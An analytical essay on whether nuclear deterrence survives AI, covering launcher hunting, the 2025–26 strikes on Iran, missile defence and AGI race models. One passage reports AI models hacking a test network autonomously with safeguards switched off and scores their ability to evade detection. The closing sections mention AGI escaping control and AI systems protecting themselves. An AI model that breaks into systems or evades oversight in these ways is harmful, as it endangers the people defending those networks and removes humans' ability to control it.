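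Launchers are hard to pick out because they are rare and lorries are common. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 500,000 heavy lorries, and a program recognises 99% of the launchers but mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. It would flag 99 launchers and 500 lorries, and miss one launcher.

Combining sensors can solve much of this problem. If a second sensor is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, both would mistake only about one lorry in a million for a launcher. False alarms would fall from 500 to about one, but the attacker would miss two launchers instead of one. It is hard to guarantee that the mistakes are independent when an enemy is trying to deceive the sensors. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher weighed about the same as a loaded articulated lorry and looked so much like one that nobody could have told the two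 apart, even with the sharpest satellite image.

Recognition programs can also be wrong without any sign of error. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that worked well on images like those in its training data. When testers gave it images of several missiles from a nearly vertical angle, it was right 25% of the time, though its estimated accuracy was 90%. That was in 2021, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. But a state can keep its best camouflage and decoys hidden until a war, so the attacker may have no examples to train its program on.

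Small changes to an object's appearance can also mislead a neural network. Researchers have designed such changes without access to the network they were trying to fool, by developing them on a network of their own. Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to help the defender too, by making fake radio messages that are hard to distinguish from real ones. They think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

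Attackers can adapt to all this, but they need time and practice, and an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would have no time to fix its system after a first failure. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot missile defence system failed at first because Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and the debris confused its software. Engineers changed the software 11 times before it worked.

### Spies, radios and roadside sensors

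Long and Green (2014) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that models of satellite coverage may make launchers look safer than they are, because satellites are only one way to find them. They note that Li considered only radar in space. They cite a precedent from the 1950s, when American intelligence had been locating Soviet air bases for years, although most RAND analysts believed that the United States did not know where the bases were. Some of the information came from questioning more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war.

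Mobile missiles rarely travel alone. The Soviet SS-25 moved with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply vehicle with a field kitchen, and at least one security vehicle. Their crews communicated by radio and probably reported to headquarters. Satellites could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, but a decoded message might give the exact position. An eavesdropper who listened for years could also learn which places the crews used and what their code names meant. In the search-area calculation, each intercepted message resets the time since the launcher was last located.

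In 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to target Soviet mobile missiles. The goal was to be able to destroy at least 50–75% of them, according to a declassified National Security Agency history. By 1988 the Air Force had studied procedures that could re-aim ten missiles in just under 12 minutes. It also paid for a stealthy drone to follow launchers inside the Soviet Union, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended.

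Long and Green list several tools that the United States has gained since then. The RQ-170, a stealthy drone, has flown undetected over Iran and Pakistan. Another system combines signals intercepted by satellites, aircraft and ground antennas in real time to locate the person speaking. Sensors small enough to pass for rocks can record passing vehicles, and agents might hide a tracking device on a launcher. AI is well suited to much of this work, which consists of finding patterns in large numbers of faint and ambiguous signals.

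The evidence that these methods worked against Soviet launchers is indirect. Censors removed the two pages on mobile missiles from the agency's history. A Russian officer, citing Western press reports, wrote that intercepted signals had revealed the positions of Soviet rail-mobile missiles. But no public source shows how many road-mobile launchers the United States could have located at any one moment. Even meeting the official goal of 50–75% would have fallen far short of a disarming strike.

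A state can make its launchers harder to find by communicating with them through landlines or couriers instead of radio. Long and Green point out that this ties launchers to fixed meeting points and slows the order to fire, so better concealment makes retaliation less certain in another way.

### China's launchers in a first strike

China's land-based force is growing quickly but remains vulnerable. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reruns a 2020 model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang for the forces of 2025 and 2035. The model assumes that in a crisis China would move its mobile missiles from their garrisons to underground sites closer to where they would fire. American sensors would have several opportunities to detect each launcher, so even moderate odds of detection each time would leave few launchers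 hidden.

In peacetime very few Chinese launchers would survive an American attack, because their garrisons are in known places. More would survive on high alert, but by the 2030s that would still mean at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads, even if China had a considerably larger force. Unless China fired before the American warheads landed, its roughly 350 new silos would add little, because none would survive an attack today and two or three would in 2035. CSIS expects American and allied forces to confine China's Type 094 submarines to waters from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States, so the submarines would not make up for these losses.

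These numbers assume that American sensors keep improving and that China estimates cautiously how many of its warheads would work. CSIS concludes that China has not substantially improved its ability to retaliate relative to the size of its build-up. That is a fair criticism of Chinese planning, but it does not mean a disarming strike is possible. Each remaining warhead would have a yield of 425 kilotons, so missile defence would have to protect up to 30 American cities.

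The United States would also run short of warheads. CSIS assumes the United States would hold back half of its deployed arsenal to deter Russia, which leaves about 885 warheads for China. Aiming two at each of China's 350 silos would use 700. The other 185 would allow about 1.4 for each of China's 130 mobile launchers, but destroying a launcher that can move may take a dozen or more. The United States could add warheads from its reserve, though that would take time.

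The United States could also use conventional cruise missiles, but these cannot reach silo fields deep inside China and might already be scarce after fighting elsewhere. Aircraft hunting launchers would have to circle over Chinese territory, and CSIS doubts that the United States could count on controlling the air in a war with China.

### The hunt for Scuds, and two raids in 2025

For years the main evidence about hunting launchers in war came from Iraq. In 1991 the American-led coalition flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers but could not confirm that it had destroyed a single mobile one.

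Long and Green give five reasons why the 1991 hunt for Iraqi Scuds is a poor guide to a nuclear strike. Before the war, American intelligence had not found the launch sites and hiding places that Iraq had prepared. Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, which left few signals to intercept. The coalition used aircraft with conventional bombs, which need a more precise location than nuclear missiles do. A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, so it is easier to move and hide. And because the Scuds threatened Israel and Saudi Arabia rather than American cities, pilots took fewer risks.

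In June 2025, after 18 months of planning, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones launched from cargo trucks nearby. The attack showed how much preparation can do against stationary weapons. CSIS puts the number of aircraft hit at 40 and cites estimates that up to 70% of Russia's operational strategic bombers were damaged or destroyed. The whole fleet shrank by only about a tenth. The 70% figure is higher because it covers only operational bombers, which are a small part of the fleet at any time, and includes damaged aircraft that may be repaired. A missile launcher is a much harder target when it is moving, but in its garrison it is as stationary as a parked bomber.

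Later that month Israel attacked Iran's launchers after years of collecting intelligence and smuggling drones into the country. It said it had destroyed 120 of them and prevented a planned salvo of 1,000 missiles. Iran's first two waves contained 150 missiles, and later waves contained only tens. Israel had surprise, agents inside Iran and far better aircraft, yet by its own count about two-thirds of the launchers survived.

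### The war on Iran in 2026

In the next, much larger campaign, the United States and Israel bombed Iran for nearly 40 days, from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire on 8 April. Israeli officials said that about 60% of Iran's launchers had been destroyed after about a week. According to The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), the figure had risen only to about two-thirds a week later, although Israel and the United States had destroyed up to 80% of Iran's air defences. Analysts thought that Iran was saving its launchers by firing fewer missiles and more drones.

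Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that American intelligence believed roughly half of Iran's launchers were still intact after five weeks of bombing. The Pentagon's spokesman called the report "completely wrong". In early April, President Trump told the nation that very few launchers were left. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had pointed to a 90% fall in missile attacks, but that could also mean that Iran was holding launchers back.

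Israel estimated at that point that 20–25% of the launchers could still operate. Much of the difference comes from what each side counted. The American figure may have included launchers trapped underground behind blocked entrances, which the Israeli figure excluded. If the two estimates otherwise agreed, a quarter or more of Iran's launchers were trapped but not destroyed.

Many of these may have come back into use. *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, a May 2026 New York Times report published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, described secret assessments that Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers and had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites. American commanders had often sealed the entrances without destroying what was inside, because they had few bombs able to reach deep bunkers and wanted to keep some for a possible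 war with China or North Korea.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours military pressure on Iran, disputed that the campaign had failed. Its *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) estimated that Iran had lost about half its launchers and a third to half of its ballistic missiles, and argued that the damage to missile factories mattered more. The American commander in the region told the Senate that the press reports were inaccurate, but gave no figure of his own.

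Estimates from November are of missiles, not launchers. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reports a US estimate of 1,500 to 2,500, though Stephen, in *Has Iran’s surviving missile arsenal changed Trump’s war calculations?*, notes that officials had low confidence in the estimate. A Western official put the stock at 1,700 or more. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes*, Iran was building about half as many missiles each month as before the war.

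Little public information exists about how AI performed against launchers in particular. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, first used algorithms to identify targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that the Maven system, which now runs on software from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in Iran. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Whatever the cause, striking listed targets faster does not update the information about them, and launchers' positions go out of date soonest.

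### Weeks of bombing and a strike that takes minutes

Some of Long and Green's objections to the Scud comparison don't apply to the war with Iran. The attackers had studied Iran's missile force for years, had far better sensors than in 1991, and were defending their own bases and cities. The hunt for launchers clearly went better than it had in Iraq, but even by the Israeli count, the most favourable to the attackers, a fifth or more of the launchers could still operate after five weeks. The same result against China's 130 mobile launchers would leave at least 26. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher to have a 90% chance of destroying all 130.

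A nuclear attacker would have much less time than the aircraft over Iran, which could return the next day to look for a launcher they had missed. In a Chinese exercise that Li describes, a crew took 27 minutes to prepare and launch a missile. Firing a missile also revealed a launcher's position in Iran, but an attacker could not find a nuclear force this way if it had not yet fired.

In other ways, a nuclear strike could do more than the war suggests. The United States and Israel rationed their best weapons and needed to hit each launcher or tunnel entrance precisely, while a nuclear warhead can miss by a few kilometres and still destroy a launcher in the open. Britzky and colleagues' sources said tunnels were a main reason more launchers had not been destroyed, and few conventional bombs can damage a tunnel as much as a nuclear warhead can. Iran had also fought Israel only months earlier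 and expected another attack. A nuclear state struck without warning might have most of its launchers in their garrisons, where CSIS found that very few of China's would survive.

The greatest danger to launchers is therefore a surprise attack before they disperse. Li suggested that China move a few at a time to new hiding places in peacetime, under cloud cover and with the warheads stored elsewhere, so that it never had to send them all out at once. Waiting for a crisis to disperse them is also risky because, as Fetter and Sankaran warn, satellites that could detect launchers preparing to leave their bases could tempt an attacker to strike first, even if the attacker could not track them once they were on the road.

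## Command links, missile defence and the attacker's remaining doubt

An attacker that cannot find every submarine and mobile launcher can still try to block the order to fire, or to shoot down the missiles the survivors launch.

### Getting the order through

Nuclear states expect attacks on their command and control, so they keep several separate ways of sending the order to launch. The United States has command centres in deep bunkers such as Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, under about 600 metres of granite. If an attacker destroys the bunkers, the United States can also command its forces from the air. From 1961 to 1990 the Strategic Air Command always had one aircraft in the air with a general on board. The Navy's E-6B aircraft now do this job. They can send launch commands straight to missiles in silos, and they trail a wire aerial about eight kilometres long to reach submarines.

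The aerial has to be long because only very long radio waves get through seawater. At the frequencies satellites use, seawater weakens a signal by hundreds of decibels per metre. At 20 kilohertz the loss is about 5 decibels per metre, so a submarine can receive an order through an aerial that it trails just below the surface. At 80 hertz the loss is only about 0.3 decibels per metre, so a signal can reach a boat more than 100 metres down, but sending a few letters takes minutes. Using several bands also guards against jamming and the effects of nuclear explosions. An explosion high in the atmosphere can disrupt short-wave radio and satellite links for hours but affects very long waves less.

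Suppose a state has six ways to send the order to retaliate, and an attacker has a 90% chance of blocking each. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has about a 53% chance of blocking all six. To raise that to 99%, it would need about a 99.8% chance of blocking each one.

The attacker also has to keep the launch order blocked. Missiles in silos may not survive a half-hour delay, but a submarine can wait for weeks while its government repairs a transmitter or sends up another aircraft. Blocking the order therefore helps the attacker only if it can destroy the remaining weapons before the order gets through.

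The calculation overestimates the victim's chances if its communication routes share a weakness. In October 2010 a faulty circuit card cut launch crews in Wyoming off from 50 Minuteman missiles, more than a tenth of those in US silos, for about 45 minutes. The Air Force said it could still have launched them from the air, using a separate route.

### What AI hacking changes

Hackers could exploit a weakness that several routes share, such as the same software, encryption keys or supplier. AI systems have quickly become much better at hacking. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. By December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest network the institute had built, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve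 Zero Energy* (2026).

This network, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls, and the institute did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

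The conditions favoured the models because the institute switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. The result is still serious for ordinary organisations. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told them to reassess their resilience.

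A nuclear command network differs from Zero Energy in ways that matter to an attacker. People monitor it constantly. Much of it has no connection to the internet, and some of it is old, single-purpose equipment that few outsiders have studied. The institute could let a model try 12 times, but a real attacker that tried and failed might reveal itself. Breaking in is also easier than silencing every route at a chosen minute and keeping them silent.

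Avoiding detection is also where the models have improved least. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% on evasion tasks, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. But OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, which includes carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. These assessments may not conflict, because no common standard defines "hardened".

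Isolating a network from the internet does not make it safe. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection. Its makers needed years and detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. AI could shorten the work, but an attacker would still need that knowledge. The network's owner can use the same AI to look for flaws, with the advantage of already having the software and wiring diagrams.

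Hacking could also start a nuclear crisis by accident. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that if a state runs its nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems, a conventional war could put its nuclear forces at risk. A government that found an intruder in such a system could not easily tell whether the intruder wanted to disrupt tank movements or prevent nuclear retaliation.

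### Decoys and saturation

If the launch order gets through, the attacker has to intercept the missiles. A long-range missile burns its engines for two to five minutes, coasts through space for about 20, and re-enters the atmosphere in the last minute or so. The United States defends against such missiles with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which attack warheads while they coast. They are meant to stop a few North Korean missiles.

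Decoys work well during the coasting phase because space has no air. A warhead-shaped balloon follows the same path as a real warhead, even though it weighs almost nothing. The air strips balloons away on re-entry, but by then the defence has only about a minute left and can protect only a small area.

If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target, firing four at each warhead raises the chance to 94%, and 44 interceptors are enough for 11 warheads. If each warhead travels with nine convincing decoys, the defence has to fire four interceptors at each of the ten objects to be sure of engaging the warhead, which takes 40 interceptors. AI could help distinguish a balloon from a warhead by small differences in heat or movement. But as with camouflaged launchers, the attacker may never have seen the decoys it would face in a war.

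### Interceptors in orbit

An interceptor that hits a missile while its engines are burning avoids this problem, because the exhaust is bright and the missile has not yet released its warheads or decoys. The interceptor has to be within a few hundred kilometres of the missile, which usually means basing it in orbit. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and is out of range for most of that time, so an attacker needs far more interceptors in orbit than it expects to use.

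Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, calculate how many it would need. They use a 1990 method by the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, who wanted to show that such a system could work. The method divides the area over which the satellites pass by the area that one interceptor can reach in time, and multiplies the result by the number of missiles:

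N = n × sin L × (2R / r)²

- N is the number of interceptors in orbit.
- n is the number of missiles that one area launches at once.
- L is the latitude of the northernmost launch site.
- R is the radius of the Earth, 6,378 km.
- r is the interceptor's speed multiplied by the time it has to act, plus the radius of the launch area. The time to act is the missile's burn time minus the time needed to detect the launch and release the interceptor.

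The table uses the case Lair and colleagues find most feasible, an interceptor that reaches 4 km a second, with a release time of 30 seconds.

| Target | Burn time | Interceptors in orbit | Initial cost | Yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 fast-burning North Korean mobile missiles (hypothetical) | 100 seconds | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 1 Chinese field of 110 silos | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $23.5 billion |
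| 1 Russian field of 34 Sarmat missiles | 245 seconds, plus 100 to release warheads | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites. The requirement in the Russian case looks modest only because interceptors are allowed to arrive as late as 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time the missile may have released most of its warheads. All three cases provide one interceptor per missile, so adding a second to cover misses would double the number needed. Low orbits decay, so about a fifth of the satellites would need replacing every year.

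The cost estimates assume a price of $1.3 million per interceptor, which Lair and colleagues consider unrealistically low. The Navy's existing SM-3 interceptor costs $27–30 million. At the assumed price, launching the satellites accounts for about 70% of the total, so AI that made interceptors almost free to design and build would save less than a third of the total unless launches also became cheaper. Launch prices might fall, since SpaceX's own cost per launch was reportedly about a fifth of what it charges customers.

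The time available to an interceptor matters most. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burned for 289 seconds in a test. By the same formula, stopping four of them would take about 410 interceptors, while stopping four missiles that burned for 100 seconds would take 5,646. If China replaced the missiles in one silo field with 100-second ones, the requirement would rise from about 27,000 interceptors to 130,000, more than the roughly 100,000 that Pimpale imagines for the whole system. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a 100-second missile would be only 5% heavier.

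AI could help the attacker most directly by shortening the release time. A highly automated system that released interceptors after 15 seconds would need 22,985 for the Chinese field, 16% fewer, but would leave no time for anyone to decide. Lair and colleagues warn that such a system might fire at a peaceful space launch, and that an enemy could trick it into wasting interceptors on cheap unarmed rockets.

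These numbers are for a full salvo, and orbital interceptors, like other missile defences, would work much better against the few missiles left after a disarming strike. Stopping each missile from the Chinese field would take about 248 interceptors in orbit, so stopping ten survivors would take about 2,500. But a single submarine could fire 12 missiles from one spot, and if they burned for 190 seconds, stopping them would take about 3,200 interceptors.

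A threatened state can respond cheaply. By the same figures, adding one missile to the field forces the other side to add 248 interceptors, at an initial cost of about $1.1 billion. A dummy missile would do the same if its engine looked real. Russia has tested giving each warhead its own small rocket, so that an interceptor arriving after the main engines stop destroys only one warhead. A threatened state could also attack the satellites. A 1990 American study estimated that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to one over undefended interceptors, though the anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive. American officials say Russia is also developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, which could disable many satellites at once.

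### What Golden Dome is building

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, against attacks of every kind, including those by Russia and China. The first stage is much narrower. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it was giving priority to defending against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on American leaders. This stage is due in 2028 and mainly connects existing weapons and sensors. The second, due in 2035, depends on technologies still in development.

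The planned constellation of orbital interceptors does not yet exist (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of components, and flight tests begin in 2027. Golden Dome's first large-scale tests checked command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

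Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over 10 years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20. Much of the gap probably exists because the two estimates cover different systems. The budget office priced one that would carry out the president's whole order, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the office on the actual design.

Funding may limit Golden Dome before physics does. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* reported in November 2026 that the Pentagon had asked for $17.1 billion through a one-off spending bill and only $398 million through the regular budget. Senate appropriators objected and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) reports doubts about whether a later administration would continue the programme.

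The two stages would affect stability in opposite ways. The first would protect American leaders from a surprise attack, which helps ensure that someone can order retaliation and does not threaten anyone else's second strike. It resembles the defence of missile sites that Schelling favoured. The second, a large constellation able to stop Chinese missiles, would threaten China's second strike. Chinese planners have to allow for the second stage while the United States builds the first, because both would use the same sensors and command software.

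### Adding the routes together

An attacker would combine these methods. Suppose the victim has 300 warheads. If the attacker destroys 95% of them, 15 survive, and if it intercepts half of those, seven or eight arrive. To get the average below one, it has to destroy about 99% and intercept about 70%, so that three warheads survive and an average of 0.9 arrive.

An attacker is still far from safe when the average number of arriving warheads is below one. The table gives the chance that no warhead arrives if each one arrives or fails independently of the others. The last column also assumes a 50% chance that the attacker completely blocks the order to fire.

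| Destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives | Same, with a 50% chance of blocking the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 7.5 | Below 0.1% | 50% |
| 99% | 50% | 1.5 | 22% | 61% |
| 99% | 70% | 0.9 | 41% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 65% | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |

At 99% and 70%, if the order gets through, the threshold formula requires a prize worth nearly one and a half times the damage from retaliation. Blocking the order helps the attacker most where its other methods are weakest. In the first row, it raises the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from almost zero to about 50%, but seven or eight warheads arrive the other half of the time.

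The table probably understates the worst outcomes, because the failures would tend to occur together. The parts of the attacker's system share sensors, software, communication links and assumptions about the enemy. If the first strike started a few minutes late, or one submarine escaped and raised the alarm, every remaining launcher and silo crew might act on the same warning. One undetected tunnel network could hide dozens of warheads.

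A less successful first strike can also overload the attacker's missile defence. Suppose the defence can engage 30 warheads and stops 70% of those it engages. If the first strike destroys 99% of the 300 warheads, three survive and about one gets through. If it destroys only 80%, 60 survive, the defence engages 30 and stops 21, and 39 get through. The defence then stops 35% of the surviving warheads instead of 70%, although its interceptors work as well as before.

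Correlation can also help the attacker, as in the earlier example of a single network tracking submarines. A system with a 95% chance of finding every weapon and a 5% chance of finding none leaves 15 survivors on average. The first row of the table has the same average, but there the attacker almost never escapes retaliation, so a leader who knew only the average would know very little about the risk.

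### A plan that nobody can rehearse

The attacker has to know these percentages before it attacks, but, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out, it cannot rehearse the whole operation. It can only test the parts, by firing interceptors at its own missiles, tracking its own submarines and attacking copies of enemy networks.

Even testing the parts thoroughly takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a system works at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row. For 99.9%, the tester needs about 3,000. The American ground-based missile defence has had roughly 20 intercept tests since 1999 and failed more than a third of them, though the crews knew roughly when the target was coming.

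AI can run millions of simulated attacks, but a simulation contains only what its makers know about the enemy. In the Zero Energy test, the institute built the network itself and still made a setup error that helped the models. Someone simulating a foreign command system would make more errors and have no way of discovering them. The real network also changes, so a flaw that an attacker found in March may be gone by June, and checking whether it still works risks revealing it to the defender.

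None of this makes an attack impossible. Doubt protects the victim only if the leader who decides whether to attack shares it, and that leader may believe an untrustworthy simulation, especially if advisers and AI systems agree with each other.

### Building time against response time

The attacker also needs its advantage to last long enough to use. It can often design a weapon in secret, but the victim can see a large number of satellites going into orbit and start to respond. Roughly, the time during which an attack might work is

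time to respond − time the attacker spends building in view

Suppose interceptors take six years to build and launch, and the victim needs three years to design countermeasures and three to deploy them. The victim is ready when the interceptors are, so it has no period of vulnerability. If AI shortens only the attacker's design work, both sides start sooner but the result is the same. If AI and robots also cut the attacker's building time to one year, the victim is vulnerable for five years. If the victim has similar AI and designs its countermeasures in four months, the period of vulnerability falls to a little over two years.

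The forecasts that expect AI to defeat retaliation therefore depend heavily on factories and rockets. Deploying the 27,319 interceptors for one Chinese field would take about 1,100 launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9, and replacing a fifth of them each year would take more than 200 launches a year. AI can speed up rocket design more easily than it can speed up a thousand launches. Golden Dome has also given US rivals far more notice than the example assumes, with ten years between the president's order and the planned completion date.

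Countermeasures vary even more in how long they take. A state can disperse its launchers within hours. It can change codes, add decoys or put more warheads on existing missiles within months or a few years. A new missile with a shorter burn time could take a decade. Russia's Sarmat had its second successful test only in May 2026, after several failures. AI would speed up the design of a new missile, but the state would still have to manufacture it and dig or refit silos.

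Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that rivals may not know about an attacker's software, unlike its other capabilities. That makes hacking and data analysis more dangerous than interceptors over the next few years. But an attacker would have to rely on them almost entirely, because the orbital defences that could intercept surviving missiles will not be ready.

Faster research on both sides would give each government less time to learn what the other has achieved. A state that once had ten years to judge a new threat might have only one. It would have to choose countermeasures on weaker evidence and would probably choose more of them.

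### What doubt does to the victim

If a government stops trusting its deterrent, its quickest option is to adopt launch on warning, which leaves it only minutes to judge whether an alarm is real. In 1983 the Soviet warning system indicated incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

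How strongly leaders should believe an alarm depends on how likely they already thought an attack was. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm every 20 years, or about one chance in 1,000 in any given week, and almost never misses a real attack. If leaders think the chance of an attack that week is one in 100,000, an alarm is false about 99 times out of 100. If they think it is one in ten, they will conclude that the same alarm is almost certainly real. A government that believes its rival is close to being able to disarm it will move towards the higher estimate.

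Building more warheads is slower and less dangerous. In the example above, doubling the victim's force to 600 would cut the chance that no warhead gets through from 41% to 16%, if the rates of destruction and interception stayed the same. But accurate new warheads would also threaten the other side's silos.

Horowitz discusses a third response, automation. He argues that states confident in their second strike have less reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces, while those that doubt it may want AI to detect attacks sooner or to keep weapons on patrol without a crew. He suggests this could explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear torpedoes and bombers, and thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be relatively more tempted to automate.

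Machine learning is poorly suited to detecting nuclear attacks because there are no real ones to learn from. Developers would have to train a system on simulated attacks, and an enemy might try to fool or hack it. Operators may also trust it too much. In an experiment that Horowitz cites, people monitoring a task with a very reliable but imperfect automatic aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid missed, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

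Horowitz also gives reasons not to be alarmed. Armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want control over them, so both have reasons to keep people in charge. A program that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when governments overestimate a new system, and to fall as they gain experience. Later, some may trust a good system too little and miss its benefits.

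Horowitz acknowledges that this theory has little evidence behind it so far, because states have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear forces. Its central prediction is plausible, but it leaves out states that automate for other reasons. He notes that authoritarian leaders may want automation because they distrust their officers, even if their missiles are safe from attack.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz proposes wider agreements that would rule out automatic launch. He expects the states that trust their second strike least to be the most reluctant to sign, because they have the most to fear from an attack that kills their leaders before anyone can order retaliation.

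## Four views on whether AI rivals could have a second strike of their own

A nuclear state protects itself by keeping some weapons that would survive an attack. States and companies competing for advanced AI, and in some arguments AI systems acting on their own, may want similar protection for themselves and their AI projects. Nobody has yet gone to war over a lead in AI, so the debate relies on models, analogies and a few precedents.

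Some writers think a second strike is impossible because whoever wins the AI race will leave the others with nothing to strike with. Others expect rivals to sabotage the leader before it wins, which would partly serve the same purpose as retaliation between nuclear states. A third group thinks nuclear weapons will keep protecting the states that have them. A fourth view is that AI itself could survive an attack if enough people held copies in enough places.

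### The winner takes everything

Tan uses the formula for a disarming nuclear strike as a contrast to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Two states compete to deploy AGI, which costs I and is worth V. With probability π the AGI is safe. With probability 1 − π it escapes control and does damage D to both states, whoever built it. S is the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The expected payoffs are

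Winner: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Loser: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, because a state that holds back suffers the catastrophe anyway if its rival deploys an unsafe system. It therefore drops out when a state compares winning with losing. Each state will try to deploy first once

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

but it can expect to gain from deploying only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

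Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". Inside it, each state rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each state 100 (D), deployment costs 10 and the loser gets nothing. The states will race for any prize worth more than 12.5, but only a prize above 37.5 would justify the risk. If D is 1,000, they will still race for any prize above 12.5, but the prize needed to justify the risk rises to 262.5. A larger D makes attacking less attractive in a nuclear standoff, but here it only widens the suicide region, the range of prizes for which states race even though the risk isn't justified.

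Confidence in one's own safety work makes the race worse. In the original example, a state that thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70% would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

Tan concludes that an AGI race has no credible second strike, because a winner with safe AGI would dominate the loser in every field and an unsafe AGI would ruin both. This conclusion depends on the loser's payoff, S, being close to zero. By Tan's formulas, the states in the example would start racing at 25 instead of 12.5 if the loser kept a quarter of the prize, and the suicide region would disappear if the loser kept 40%. Tan uses this result to argue for a treaty that shares the gains from AGI, but a loser might also keep a share by catching up or by stealing the winner's model.

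Three papers give reasons to expect this. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney noted in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models if it wanted to. A July 2026 RAND paper argues that states or companies that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they withstood accidents and disruption better. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to reach some fields years before others, so that no single moment gives one state control of everything.

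However, a small gap today is weaker evidence than it looks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that fully automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Also, if both governments think the loser will get nothing, they will race as Tan predicts, even if both are wrong.

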